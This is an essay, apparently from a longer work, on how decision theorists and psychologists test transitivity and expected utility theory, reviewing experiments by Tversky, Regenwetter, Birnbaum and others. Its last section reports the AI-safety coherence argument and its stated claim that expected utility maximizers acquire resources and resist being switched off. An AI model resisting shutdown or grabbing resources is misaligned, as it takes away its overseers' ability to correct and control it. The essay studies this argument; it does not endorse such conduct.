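Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people in Jerusalem two choices. The first was between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000. The second was between a one-in-five chance of $400 and a one-in-ten chance of $1,000. Davidson reports that almost all took the certain $400 in the first choice and the chance of $1,000 in the second. Educated and naive subjects chose alike, and other sums and probabilities gave similar results.

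No utility function over money fits both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0, they imply

u($400) > ½ u($1,000) and

⅒ u($1,000) > ⅕ u($400).

Multiplying the lower line by five gives ½ u($1,000) > u($400), which contradicts the upper line. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, attribute such choices to a "certainty effect", the tendency to underweight merely probable outcomes relative to certain ones.

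Tversky pointed out that the contradiction arises only if money describes the outcomes completely. Someone who loses the even-odds gamble has missed a sure $400, and nobody who loses a gamble in the second choice has done that. If "nothing, having missed a sure $400" has a utility of −m, the first choice implies only that

u($400) > ½ u($1,000) − ½ m.

If $1,000 has a utility of 1 and $400 a utility of 0.45, the second choice fits because 0.1 is more than 0.09, and the first fits as long as m is more than 0.1. Tversky wrote that "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms" if there are no constraints on how we describe them. Davidson cited this to support his own doubts about what could refute decision theory.

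But the redescription is also a claim about what people dislike, and further choices could contradict it. Suppose a subject finds a 20 percent chance of $400 exactly as good as a 9 percent chance of $1,000, so $400 has a utility of 0.45. She also finds $400 for certain as good as a 56 percent chance of $1,000, which makes m, her dislike of missing a sure $400, equal to 0.25. With both values fixed, an experimenter can test the redescription by offering her a choice between $400 for certain and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of $400, some chance of $1,000, and nothing otherwise. She should be indifferent when the chance of $1,000 is 44.8 percent. If she requires 55 percent, a fixed dislike of missing a sure $400 does not explain her choices.

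A defender could reply that missing the $400 feels different in each gamble, and give "nothing" a different utility in each. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* discusses the extreme version, which pairs every outcome with the act that led to it, so that no outcome belongs to more than one act. Buchak objected that on this approach we can learn nothing from a person's choices between some acts about how she will choose between others.

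The post replies that the choices become informative again if we fix a rule for how an outcome's utility depends on the act. Under one such rule, if a gamble pays $1,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise, the $1,000 is worth only p times as much as $1,000 for certain, so the gamble's expected utility is p² × u($1,000). Extended to gambles with several prizes, this rule fits the Allais choices of someone who values five million twice as much as one million. But it can't fit the choices in Jerusalem, because the first requires that u($400) > ¼ u($1,000) and the second requires the reverse. So even a redescription that covers every outcome can be wrong if it comes with a rule.

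### Removing any cycle

The same technique works on transitivity. The woman in the earlier example took A over B, B over C and C over A. If B offered beside A is a different option from B offered beside C, her choices fit the ranking

B beside C, then C, then A, then B beside A,

and no cycle remains. If we split all three options in this way, the three pairs contain six options, each of which appears only once. Two of the eight possible records used to fit no ranking, and now all eight fit one. The same is true however many options there are, since no two comparisons have an option in common.

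Some redescriptions of this kind are sensible. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. It seems fair to treat staying at home as a different option when it is cowardly. His ranking is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

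Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, who is buying shares and wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" counts as a separate option, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

### Changes of taste

A defender of transitivity can also keep the same description of the options and say that the chooser changed her mind. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, gives the example of Cyril, who chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. We can infer from his last choice that he has changed his mind and now ranks H above G and G above F. Any sequence of choices allows a similar inference, so no sequence can violate transitivity.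 The claim that Cyril's preferences form a "simple ordering", or single ranking, is then vacuous.

Asking Cyril for his whole ranking at once doesn't help. Suppose he can press one of several buttons, each labelled with a ranking, and he presses the one labelled F-G-H-F. The book points out that a defender could still say Cyril's tastes changed while he was reading the label.

Ward Edwards, the psychologist who tested the effect of wording on wagers, had dismissed this worry in 1954 as a quibble. He argued that unless we assume tastes stay constant during an experiment, "no experiments on choice can ever be meaningful". The book replies that the theory might survive if it were meant to explain less, and that if it can't survive, that is no reason to reject the quibble. This seems right, since needing an assumption doesn't make it true, but experimenters can often check whether tastes are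 constant.

Davidson, Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey suggested treating each choice as evidence of a lasting disposition. A cycle is then evidence against a rational ranking, though they would reconsider if they learned that the person had changed his mind. The book objects that someone who changes his mind after every choice has a series of momentary rankings, each of them rational. That is possible, but the objection ignores their condition that we learn of the change. Transitivity becomes vacuous only if the cycle itself is enough to show that tastes changed. If the observer needs separate evidence, such as Cyril saying that he no longer likes F, some cycles will count as violations.

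Repeating the choices also makes the escape less plausible. Tversky conceded that one can always blame a change of taste, but only in the absence of replication. If Cyril goes through the same three pairs ten times and cycles every time, any three choices in a row form a cycle, so one ranking can explain at most two in a row. His 30 choices then require at least 15 successive rankings and 14 changes of mind, all of which have to keep step with the questions. (Statistical models can deal with tastes that vary less conveniently.)

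### Broome's rule

Broome's rule is to treat two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that would make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a "justifier". If staying at home really is worse when it is cowardly, that difference is a justifier and Maurice's preferences are transitive. Herb wants Fiat shares only for their return, and nothing about Volkswagen changes that return, so Fiat is a single option and Herb's preferences form a cycle.

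Broome also gives a version that lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. He regards the two versions as essentially the same condition, but Herb violates transitivity only under the first. Under the second, Herb's fault is that he isn't indifferent between Fiat beside Renault and Fiat beside Volkswagen.

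Either way, the tester has to judge what it is rational to care about before he can test anyone. Broome intends this, and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) he uses it against the view, inspired by David Hume, that combinations of preferences can be irrational but no single preference can. He argues that someone who holds this view can't accept his rule, because it makes some single preferences irrational, and that without the rule she can't call any combination irrational either. He concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*).

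According to Buchak, Bermúdez objects that we can't apply the rule without already knowing which preferences are rational, which is what we wanted the theory to tell us. Filipović adds that it is often unclear what counts as a justifier. Suppose Maurice doesn't want to stay at home because he would spend the day watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly having just turned down real ones. To decide whether this makes staying at home a worse option, we have to know whether it is reasonable to count this feeling. If it is, we need to explain why it isn't reasonable to count Herb's hatred of buying Fiat beside Volkswagen.

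A person can still fail a test that uses Broome's rule. A tester can think that cowardice matters and the neighbouring share doesn't without having any opinion about cycles, so his judgement doesn't settle the result in advance. The test becomes circular only if he decides what counts as a justifier by checking whether it would remove the cycle.

Broome's rule is less suitable for describing how people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die, although the two choices offer the same results. Buchak notes that a theory for judging choices should treat "200 saved" and "400 die" as one outcome if nobody ought to distinguish them, while a theory for explaining choices has to treat them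 as two. A subject who violates an axiom under Broome's rule may therefore still rank the options consistently as she sees them.

### What the chooser cares about

Mamou thinks a description should include everything the chooser cares about. If Maurice cares about cowardice, a list containing only home, Rome and mountaineering is incomplete. If he doesn't, the list is complete and his preferences are irrational. He can't claim that the descriptions with and without cowardice are both complete. In Mamou's view, decision theory doesn't determine which description is right, and a separate theory of how to represent decisions should.

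This rule requires us to judge only what the person cares about, not what it is rational to care about. But Filipović objects that it allows almost any redescription. Herb, for example, does care whether Fiat is next to Volkswagen. Whenever someone's choices form a cycle, she values some option differently depending on the alternative, and she will usually have a reason. If her interests determine both what the options are and how she ranks them, we should rarely expect to find her irrational.

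So the tester needs evidence besides the cycle of what the person cares about. James Dreier (1996) suggested asking about preferences that nobody could act on. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", but he can imagine which he would like better. If he would prefer home if staying there wouldn't be cowardly, his ranking is genuine. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences formed a cycle, or didn't care how the options were paired, his preferences are irrational.

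Mamou answers with Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She need not prefer home to mountaineering under any description, so she may fail Maurice's test although her reasons are as good as his. One could instead ask whether she would prefer Rome to home if Rome didn't make her homesick. Mamou objects that checking every such comparison would be very demanding for people and wouldn't explain which options are relevant.

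Filipović objects that Herb can pass too, since he only has to say that he would prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. This is a serious problem if imagined preferences are the only evidence, but Maurice's reason also has consequences for choices he can actually make. Suppose he climbed the same mountain last year, so nobody, including him, would think him a coward for staying at home now. His ranking then implies that he will stay at home. If he goes mountaineering instead, and nothing else in his ranking has changed, his preferences form a cycle even though cowardice plays no part.

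Herb's original reason has no such consequences, because it mentions only the pair he is choosing between. Filipović points out that Herb could invent a better reason, for instance that Italian shares do worse beside German ones because of the two countries' history in the Second World War. This reason would be silly, but it implies that Herb should also avoid other Italian shares when German ones are available, and he might not do so.

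### The last apple in the basket

Amartya Sen's examples compare choices from menus of different sizes. In one, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing, and she takes nothing. If the basket had also held a second apple, she would have taken the first. No single ranking fits both choices, because one puts taking nothing above taking the first apple and the other puts it below. Together they violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Yet her choices make sense if she thinks it rude to take the last apple.

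Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". We can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. A guest who cared only about eating fruit would be making a mistake if she made the same two choices.

Menus can also change what people believe. In an example from Luce and Raiffa (1957), a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want the frog's legs, but he may take them as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to cook a steak well.

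Sen's argument is a convincing objection to calling the guest irrational on the basis of her choices alone. But whatever her aims are, those choices still refute the hypothesis that she has one fixed ranking of taking nothing and taking each of the two apples. An economist needs to know her aims only to decide what to conclude from this. He can test his guess about them by telling her that there are plenty more apples in the kitchen. If politeness was her reason, she should now take the last one in the basket.

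Such examples also do not establish that the relation "better overall" can be intransitive. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that, on the most plausible interpretations, letting an option's value depend on the available alternatives is necessary but not sufficient for intransitivity.

Filipović proposes that we stop redescribing options and accept that rationality doesn't always require transitivity. Maurice's preferences can then be intransitive without being irrational, while transitivity might still apply to someone who is only comparing returns on shares. This avoids having to say which redescriptions are legitimate, but it means deciding where transitivity applies, and Sen's argument suggests that we can't do that without knowing what people are trying to achieve.

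### What to fix before seeing the choices

An experimenter can avoid judging what it is rational to care about by fixing how outcomes are described before he collects any data. If, for example, he describes each outcome only as a sum of money, regardless of the other options, Tversky and Kahneman's subjects violate expected utility theory. Someone could reply that the subjects disliked missing the sure $400. But he has chosen m, the strength of that dislike, to fit their choices, so those choices are no evidence for his explanation. To test it, he has to state the value of m and use it to predict new choices.

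This rule relies on a guess about what the subjects notice and care about. If the guess is wrong, they may fail the test even though their preferences satisfy the axiom. The experimenter can reduce this risk by asking other subjects beforehand what mattered to them, or by varying the feature he suspects is important.

Descriptions fixed in advance can still be too fine to test transitivity. An experimenter who decided beforehand to treat every option as new in every pair would never find a cycle. Transitivity can be violated only if the comparisons form a loop under his descriptions. Maurice's original three comparisons don't form a loop once we distinguish staying at home with cowardice from staying at home without it. Adding a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice closes the loop. The experimenter should also decide in advance how long he will assume that tastes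 stay constant, and what evidence, apart from a cycle, would persuade him that they had changed.

Another example that Mamou credits to Sen shows how this could work. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness you take the small apple over the big one. An experimenter could decide beforehand to count taking the big apple as a different option only when someone else will have to eat the small one. He could then offer you the same three pairs several times in one afternoon, with nobody waiting to eat what you leave. If you still took the small apple over the big one, and chose as before from the other two pairs, he could not explain your choices with any redescription he had agreed to accept.

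## Whether a cycle of choices shows a cycle of preferences

Even when an experimenter has settled in advance which options count as the same, people may change their answers. If he offers a woman the same two gambles twenty times, she may take one fourteen times and the other six. A cycle of choices may therefore come from a slip or a change of mind, so every test of transitivity needs a theory of why choices vary.

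### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment on human transitivity is Amos Tversky's "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969). He used five gambles, each of which offered a chance of winning a single prize. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give these equivalents in 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 |
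| b | 8/24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 |

With each step down the table, the prize falls by $1.40 and the chance of winning rises by about four percentage points. Tversky thought that some people would ignore such a small difference in the chances and take the bigger prize, but would choose the better chance when the difference was large. Such a person would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

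Tversky began with 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each of them faced all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to stop them from remembering their answers. Like Davidson and Carlsmith, he took a person to prefer whichever option she chose most often. His test was whether these majorities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½,

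where P(A,B) is the probability that she takes A over B. Some of the eight had majorities that formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

Selecting subjects this way is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether anyone has cyclic preferences, though it can't show how many people do. The statistics were a bigger problem, because Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed the data and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant. Few people noticed this correction, which Regenwetter and colleagues found had fewer than 25 citations over 20 years, compared with more than 600 for Tversky's paper.

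### Three transitive rules that make a cycle

Even a clear violation of weak stochastic transitivity would not show that someone's preferences are intransitive. Consider three gambles from an experiment by Butler and Pogrebna (2018), each with three equally likely prizes:

| Gamble | Top prize | Middle prize | Worst prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £15 | £15 | £3 |
| B | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| C | £27 | £5 | £5 |

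Birnbaum (2021) points out in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that someone who goes by the middle prize ranks the options A, B, C. Someone who goes by the worst prize ranks them B, C, A, and someone who goes by the top prize ranks them C, A, B.

Suppose a woman uses each of these rules a third of the time. She takes A over B except when she goes by the worst prize, B over C except when she goes by the top prize, and C over A except when she goes by the middle prize. She therefore makes each of these choices two times in three, and her more frequent choices form a cycle, although the ranking each rule gives her is transitive. Three voters, each with one of these rankings, would produce the same cycle by majority vote. Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority votes can cycle in this way.

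Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, which asks whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. For three options, a mixture has to satisfy the triangle inequality,

1 ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

The reason is that any ranking agrees with one or two of the judgements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", since agreeing with all three or none would be a cycle. The sum for a mixture is an average over its rankings, so it must lie between 1 and 2. For the woman with three rules, it is 2. For the monkey who chose cyclically nine times in ten, it would be 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

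This test assumes that a person has a transitive ranking each time she chooses, but it isn't circular, because her choices can contradict the assumption. With five options, the test consists of 20 inequalities, and a set of choice probabilities satisfies them all if and only if some mixture of transitive rankings would produce it.

The test is also stricter than Tversky's in some cases. Suppose a man takes A over B nine times in ten, B over C nine times in ten, and A over C seven times in ten. His majority choices form the ranking A, B, C, but his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is too high for any mixture.

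### What the reanalysis found

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight subjects, six had choice proportions that violated at least one triangle inequality. The violation was statistically significant for only one of them and borderline for another. Since Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 for their cyclical choices, one significant result might well be due to chance.

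They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students chose between Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, between new gambles that all had an expected value of $8.80, and between chances of winning goods such as sandwiches or film rentals. Each student faced every pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. With a 5 percent error rate, one would expect two or three by chance.

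To check that the test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities broke the inequalities, and the test detected 77 percent of them. But the simulation did not show how many people with irrational preferences have choice probabilities that satisfy the inequalities. Someone who settles every pair by tossing a coin has a sum of 1.5, which is well within the limits. One student's choices among the gambles of equal expected value contained 55 cycles in 200 sets of three, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin tosses, yet showed no statistically significant violation of the inequalities. The student may have had a different transitive ranking from one moment to the next, or no ranking at all.

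### Asking every question twice

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that evidence for intransitivity is weak but objects to the test. Suppose a man goes through the three pairs 100 times. In 66 rounds he takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 he makes the opposite three choices. Every round is a cycle, yet his sum is 3 × 0.66 = 1.98, so he passes. His overall proportions are almost the same as those of the woman with three transitive rules. We can only tell them apart if we know which choices each of them made in the same round, and Tversky's data do not survive in that form.

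Regenwetter and colleagues looked only at overall proportions because they assumed that a person draws a new ranking for every question, independently of the last. In that case, the choices within a round carry no further information. Birnbaum tested this assumption on data from their 18 students by checking how closely each student's answers in one round matched those in another. For 15 of the 18, the match was worse the further apart the rounds were. If the draws were independent, the chance of so many students showing this pattern would be only 0.4 percent. People's preferences seem to drift during an experiment rather than being drawn afresh for each question.

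The test also doesn't allow for mistakes, so someone with a single transitive ranking can fail it. The man whose sum was 2.1 may always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but press the wrong button or misread the question 10 percent of the time in each of the first two comparisons and 30 percent of the time in the third. These mistakes would produce his choice probabilities, which no mixture of rankings could produce without mistakes.

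Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. The experimenter asks each question twice in the same session, with other questions in between. He assumes that the person's true preferences stay the same within a session, though they may change between sessions, and that each question has its own error rate e, with errors independent of one another. If the two answers to a question differ, at least one was an error. Under these assumptions, the probability that they differ is

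2e(1 − e),

so if someone reverses 18 percent of her answers to a question, its error rate is 10 percent. The experimenter doesn't need to assume transitivity to calculate this.

To see why repetition helps, suppose every question has an error rate of 10 percent. Someone who truly ranks the options A, B, C will show a cycle if she makes a slip only when comparing A with C, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. She will show the opposite cycle if she makes a slip in both of the other comparisons but not in this one, which has a probability of 0.009. So she shows a cycle in 9 percent of single rounds. But she shows the same cycle twice in a row only

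0.081² + 0.009² ≈ 0.7

percent of the time. Someone whose true preferences are cyclic will repeat her cycle whenever she gets through all six questions without a slip, which has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Seeing a particular cycle once is nine times as likely if she truly has those cyclic preferences as if she has the ranking A, B, C. Seeing it twice is 81 times as likely.

Asking each question twice also makes the model overidentified, so the experimenter can test the model itself. With three pairs there are eight possible patterns of true preference. Their shares add up to 1, so he has to estimate seven shares and three error rates, ten numbers in all. If he asks each question once, there are eight possible patterns of answers, which give him only seven independent frequencies. If he asks twice, there are 64 patterns and 63 independent frequencies, 53 more than the numbers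 he has to estimate. He can test transitivity separately by setting the shares of both cycles to zero and checking whether the model fits significantly worse.

An earlier analysis by Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) lacked this surplus. They assumed that nobody had cyclic preferences and attributed every cycle to error. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, this required some error rates above 25 percent. The analysis shows how often people would have to err if their preferences were transitive, but it isn't evidence that their preferences are transitive, because it assumes that they are.

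### How many people have cyclic preferences

Birnbaum found very few people with intransitive preferences over gambles like Tversky's. In his experiment with Gutierrez (2007), 327 people chose between versions with prizes 100 times larger than the originals. He estimated that only 1 percent were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles. The choices for all ten pairs of gambles fitted the assumption that errors are independent, but badly violated the assumption that repeated choices are independent.

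He also doubts Tversky's explanation for the cycles. If people compared gambles one feature at a time, as Tversky proposed, they would ignore the probability of the larger prize when it is the same in both gambles. But 95 percent of people preferred a gamble that pays $4.25 with a probability of 5 percent and $3.25 otherwise to one that pays $7.25 with a probability of 5 percent and $1.25 otherwise. When both probabilities were raised to 95 percent, only 7 percent still preferred the first gamble.

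Butler and Pogrebna found much stronger evidence. They designed gambles A, B and C to detect people who always take whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. If the gambles are independent, A pays more than B two times in three, B pays more than C two times in three, and C pays more than A five times in nine. Anyone who follows this rule therefore has cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people these three gambles and ten similar sets, and asked each question twice.

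*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) reports convincing evidence of intransitivity in three of the 11 sets, but in the opposite direction to the one the rule predicts. With A, B and C, 26 people chose B over A, C over B and A over C both times, and nobody repeated the predicted cycle. In the other two sets, 12 and 17 people repeated the unexpected cycle. Birnbaum estimated that 51, 34 and 38 percent of people truly had these cyclic preferences. The estimates are higher than the counts because even someone with cyclic preferences must make all six choices without a slip to repeat the cycle.

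The 51 percent is the least reliable of these estimates, because the true-and-error model fits that set badly. Its measure of misfit was 156, when about 53 would be normal. For the other two sets it was 68 and 66, which is within the range of chance, and transitivity still failed clearly in both. The subjects also ranked the three gambles in each set between the two rounds. This may have changed their preferences, but it would probably make cycles rarer.

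An average over 100 people doesn't show whether a few of them always have cyclic preferences or many of them sometimes do. So Birnbaum gave 22 people the same kind of gambles in 30 sessions each, asking every question twice per session. Most people's choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study.

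This is good evidence that some people have cyclic preferences between some gambles, provided their preferences don't change within a session. If a woman switches from one transitive rule to another between questions, and does so in the same order both times, she will also repeat a cycle. That seems unlikely when the experimenter randomizes the order of the questions, but certain pairs might prompt certain rules. If comparing B with C always draws her attention to the top prize, for example, she will consistently choose as if her preferences were cyclic. It is then hard to say in what sense her preferences are transitive, since she doesn't keep to a single ranking across the three pairs.

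### Response times as evidence

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) try another way to separate preferences from error, using how long people take to choose. They cite Birnbaum's reanalysis as one of the arguments that errors and changing preferences could explain the cycles, although he concluded that these could not explain the cycles in three sets. They aim to find cycles that no transitive preferences could explain, whatever form the errors take.

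In their model, a person has a momentary strength of preference each time she chooses between X and Y. It is positive when she takes X and negative when she takes Y. Errors make it fluctuate around an average, and she prefers X if that average is positive. The errors can follow any pattern, and can differ from pair to pair, as long as they average out to zero.

She can take X more often and still prefer Y in this sense. Suppose her strength of preference for X over Y is +1 six times in ten and −3 four times in ten. She then takes X six times in ten, but her average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so she prefers Y. To detect such cases, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when their momentary preference is stronger. In this example, she would choose Y faster than X.

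They prove that she prefers X, or is at least indifferent, if for every time limit t,

P(she takes X within t) ≥ P(she takes Y within t).

When this holds, a preference of any given strength for X is at least as common as an equally strong preference for Y, so the average preference for X over Y can't be negative. In the example, a short enough time limit would leave only the quick choices of Y, so the condition fails and the method yields no conclusion. If the condition holds for every pair in a cycle, and at least one preference is strict, the average preferences are cyclic. Transitive preferences could not have produced these averages, because differences between fixed utilities never form a cycle.

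They applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles. In one, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people faced 20 pairs 48 times each, half the time with a limit of four seconds. In the other, by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people in a brain scanner faced ten pairs 20 times each, always with that limit. The results, averaged over subjects, were:

| | Davis-Stober's data | Kalenscher's data |
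|---|---|---|
| Choices for which the method determined a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles for which it determined every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that were actually cyclic | 19% | 14% |

Many people had cyclic preferences. In Davis-Stober's data, everyone for whom the researchers could calculate a share had some cyclic results, ranging from 2 to 40 percent per person. In Kalenscher's data, the share ranged from 0 to 50 percent, and at least half the subjects had some.

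In a revised version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) add a simpler check. If cycles of majority choices were mostly due to error, they should usually include a slow decision, because people make more errors and decide more slowly when they are close to indifferent. But in 54 percent of the cycles in Davis-Stober's data and 90 percent of those in Kalenscher's, the subject decided every pair faster than their own median time. They write that their approach "settles the debate". The library record for *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) lists it as an unrefereed working paper.

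The conclusion depends heavily on the link between speed and strength of preference. Take the woman who goes by the middle, worst and top prizes a third of the time each, and suppose she takes the same time to compare any two prizes. Within any time limit, she will take A over B twice as often as B over A, and likewise for B over C and C over A. Anyone using the method will conclude that her preferences are cyclic, although every ranking she uses is transitive.

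A defender could reply that she takes B over A only when she goes by the worst prize, which puts B at the top of her ranking and A at the bottom. She should then choose B especially fast, and the method would be inconclusive. This reply is right if her speed depends on how far apart the gambles are in her ranking at that moment. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite the regularity that people answer easy questions faster than hard ones. Their method requires the more specific regularity that a person answers the same question faster on occasions when her preference is stronger. Researchers could check this by telling subjects which prize to go by on each occasion, in the proportions above, and seeing whether the method indicates a cycle.

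Sample size is also a problem. The theorem concerns exact probabilities, but Kalenscher's subjects faced each pair only 20 times. When a subject chose an option just once, the researchers had to estimate from only one response time how quickly she tends to choose it.

The same approach can test independence. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues apply a method of this kind to new data on choices like those that Allais, and later Tversky and Kahneman, studied. They conclude that error can't explain the violations of independence.

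Each of these tests could have gone against transitivity, but they rely on different assumptions:

| Test | What it assumes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | People prefer what they choose most often | Whether these majorities are transitive |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Every choice follows a ranking without error, and people draw rankings independently | Whether any mixture of rankings fits the choice proportions |
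| Birnbaum | Preferences stay fixed within a session, and errors are independent | Whether rankings and errors alone can explain the patterns of answers |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Stronger momentary preferences lead to faster choices, and errors average out to zero | Whether average preferences are cyclic |

### When people have to choose

All four tests also rely on completeness, because the subjects had to choose one gamble from every pair. Birnbaum mentions a person who is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome. Adding a dollar to the trip to Rome doesn't change those odds, though she would certainly choose Rome with the dollar over Rome without it.

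If an experimenter makes her choose, she may take Rome over Paris, Paris over Rome with the dollar, and Rome with the dollar over Rome alone. These choices form a cycle, which will occur one time in four if she tosses a coin whenever Paris is an option. But she can make all three choices even if her only preference is for Rome with the dollar over Rome alone.

If she has no preference about Paris because she is indifferent in both comparisons, she violates transitivity, which would require her to be indifferent to the dollar as well. If she has no view about how Paris compares with Rome, she violates only completeness. A forced choice can't distinguish these cases, since it records a strict preference either way.

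Asking someone each question twice helps if she tosses a new coin each time, because she will then repeat the cycle only one time in 16. But she may stick to her first answer to each question for the rest of the session. She will then repeat any cycle, and the true-and-error model will count it as a true preference. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend avoiding forced choices when testing transitivity. In a later experiment, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2010) let people say they were indifferent, and a mixture of transitive rankings with ties fitted the answers. The extra option accommodates people who are indifferent but not people who have no view.

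In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) showed 308 subjects in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries, five times each, with no feedback. Subjects could avoid or put off choosing from any menu at a small expected cost. They did so infrequently, and mainly when the choice was difficult.

By the last round, 57.5 percent of the subjects made choices that fitted a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first round. The number who violated transitivity also fell. Davidson and Carlsmith found a similar pattern, and here too it is unclear whether people were discovering their preferences or forming them. About a quarter of the subjects were consistent with a ranking in all 75 decisions, if the ranking could include ties.

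Allowing ties raises the old worry about circularity. Davidson and Marschak noted in 1959 that one could treat every reversal and every cycle as a sign of indifference, but this "would probably make indifference all-pervasive", and every record of choices would then pass the test of rationality. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) limit this problem by looking for the ranking with ties that best matches each subject's choices and checking whether it fits all of them. A ranking with few ties can still fail to fit, so the explanation is testable as long as researchers report how many ties they needed.

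Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment had no group that was obliged to choose, so it can't show how much difference the freedom to decline made. They report that three earlier studies, by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), Gerasimou (2021) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), found unforced choices to be significantly more consistent than forced ones. This is what one would expect if forced choices create false cycles. But a person who declines a comparison also has fewer chances to be inconsistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou partly guard against this by counting it as a violation when someone takes A over B and B over C but declines to choose between A and C. But if she declines to choose between A and B, those three options no longer test her consistency. A fairer comparison would exclude from the forced group's data the pairs that people in the other group tend to decline, and then see whether a difference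 remains.

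## What coherence theorems establish about agents

Dohmen and Gerasimou let their subjects decline to choose because people may have no view on some comparisons. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether a highly capable machine could also have no view on some comparisons. Since the late 2000s, many have relied on an argument that it could not, because agents without complete and consistent preferences end up losing things they care about. If the argument is sound, an observer can assume such machines are coherent before seeing any of their choices.

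The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, sets it out in three steps:

1. Coherence theorems state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximizing expected utility.

Thornley says that one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in no such respect. People who use the coherence argument usually add that an expected utility maximizer will pursue goals, try to acquire resources and resist attempts to switch it off. Both of the argument's premises depend on what the agent cares about, so it matters how we find out what that is.

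### Three pence for nothing

The usual illustration is the money pump. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first one in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with C and a pound to spend, and a trader charges her a penny for each swap.

| | What she holds | Her money |
|---|---|---|
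| At the start | C | 100p |
| After the first swap | B | 99p |
| After the second swap | A | 98p |
| After the third swap | C | 97p |

If a penny is too little to reverse her preferences, she prefers each row to the one above it. Yet she ends up with what she had at the start, less three pence, and the trader can repeat the trades until she has no money left.

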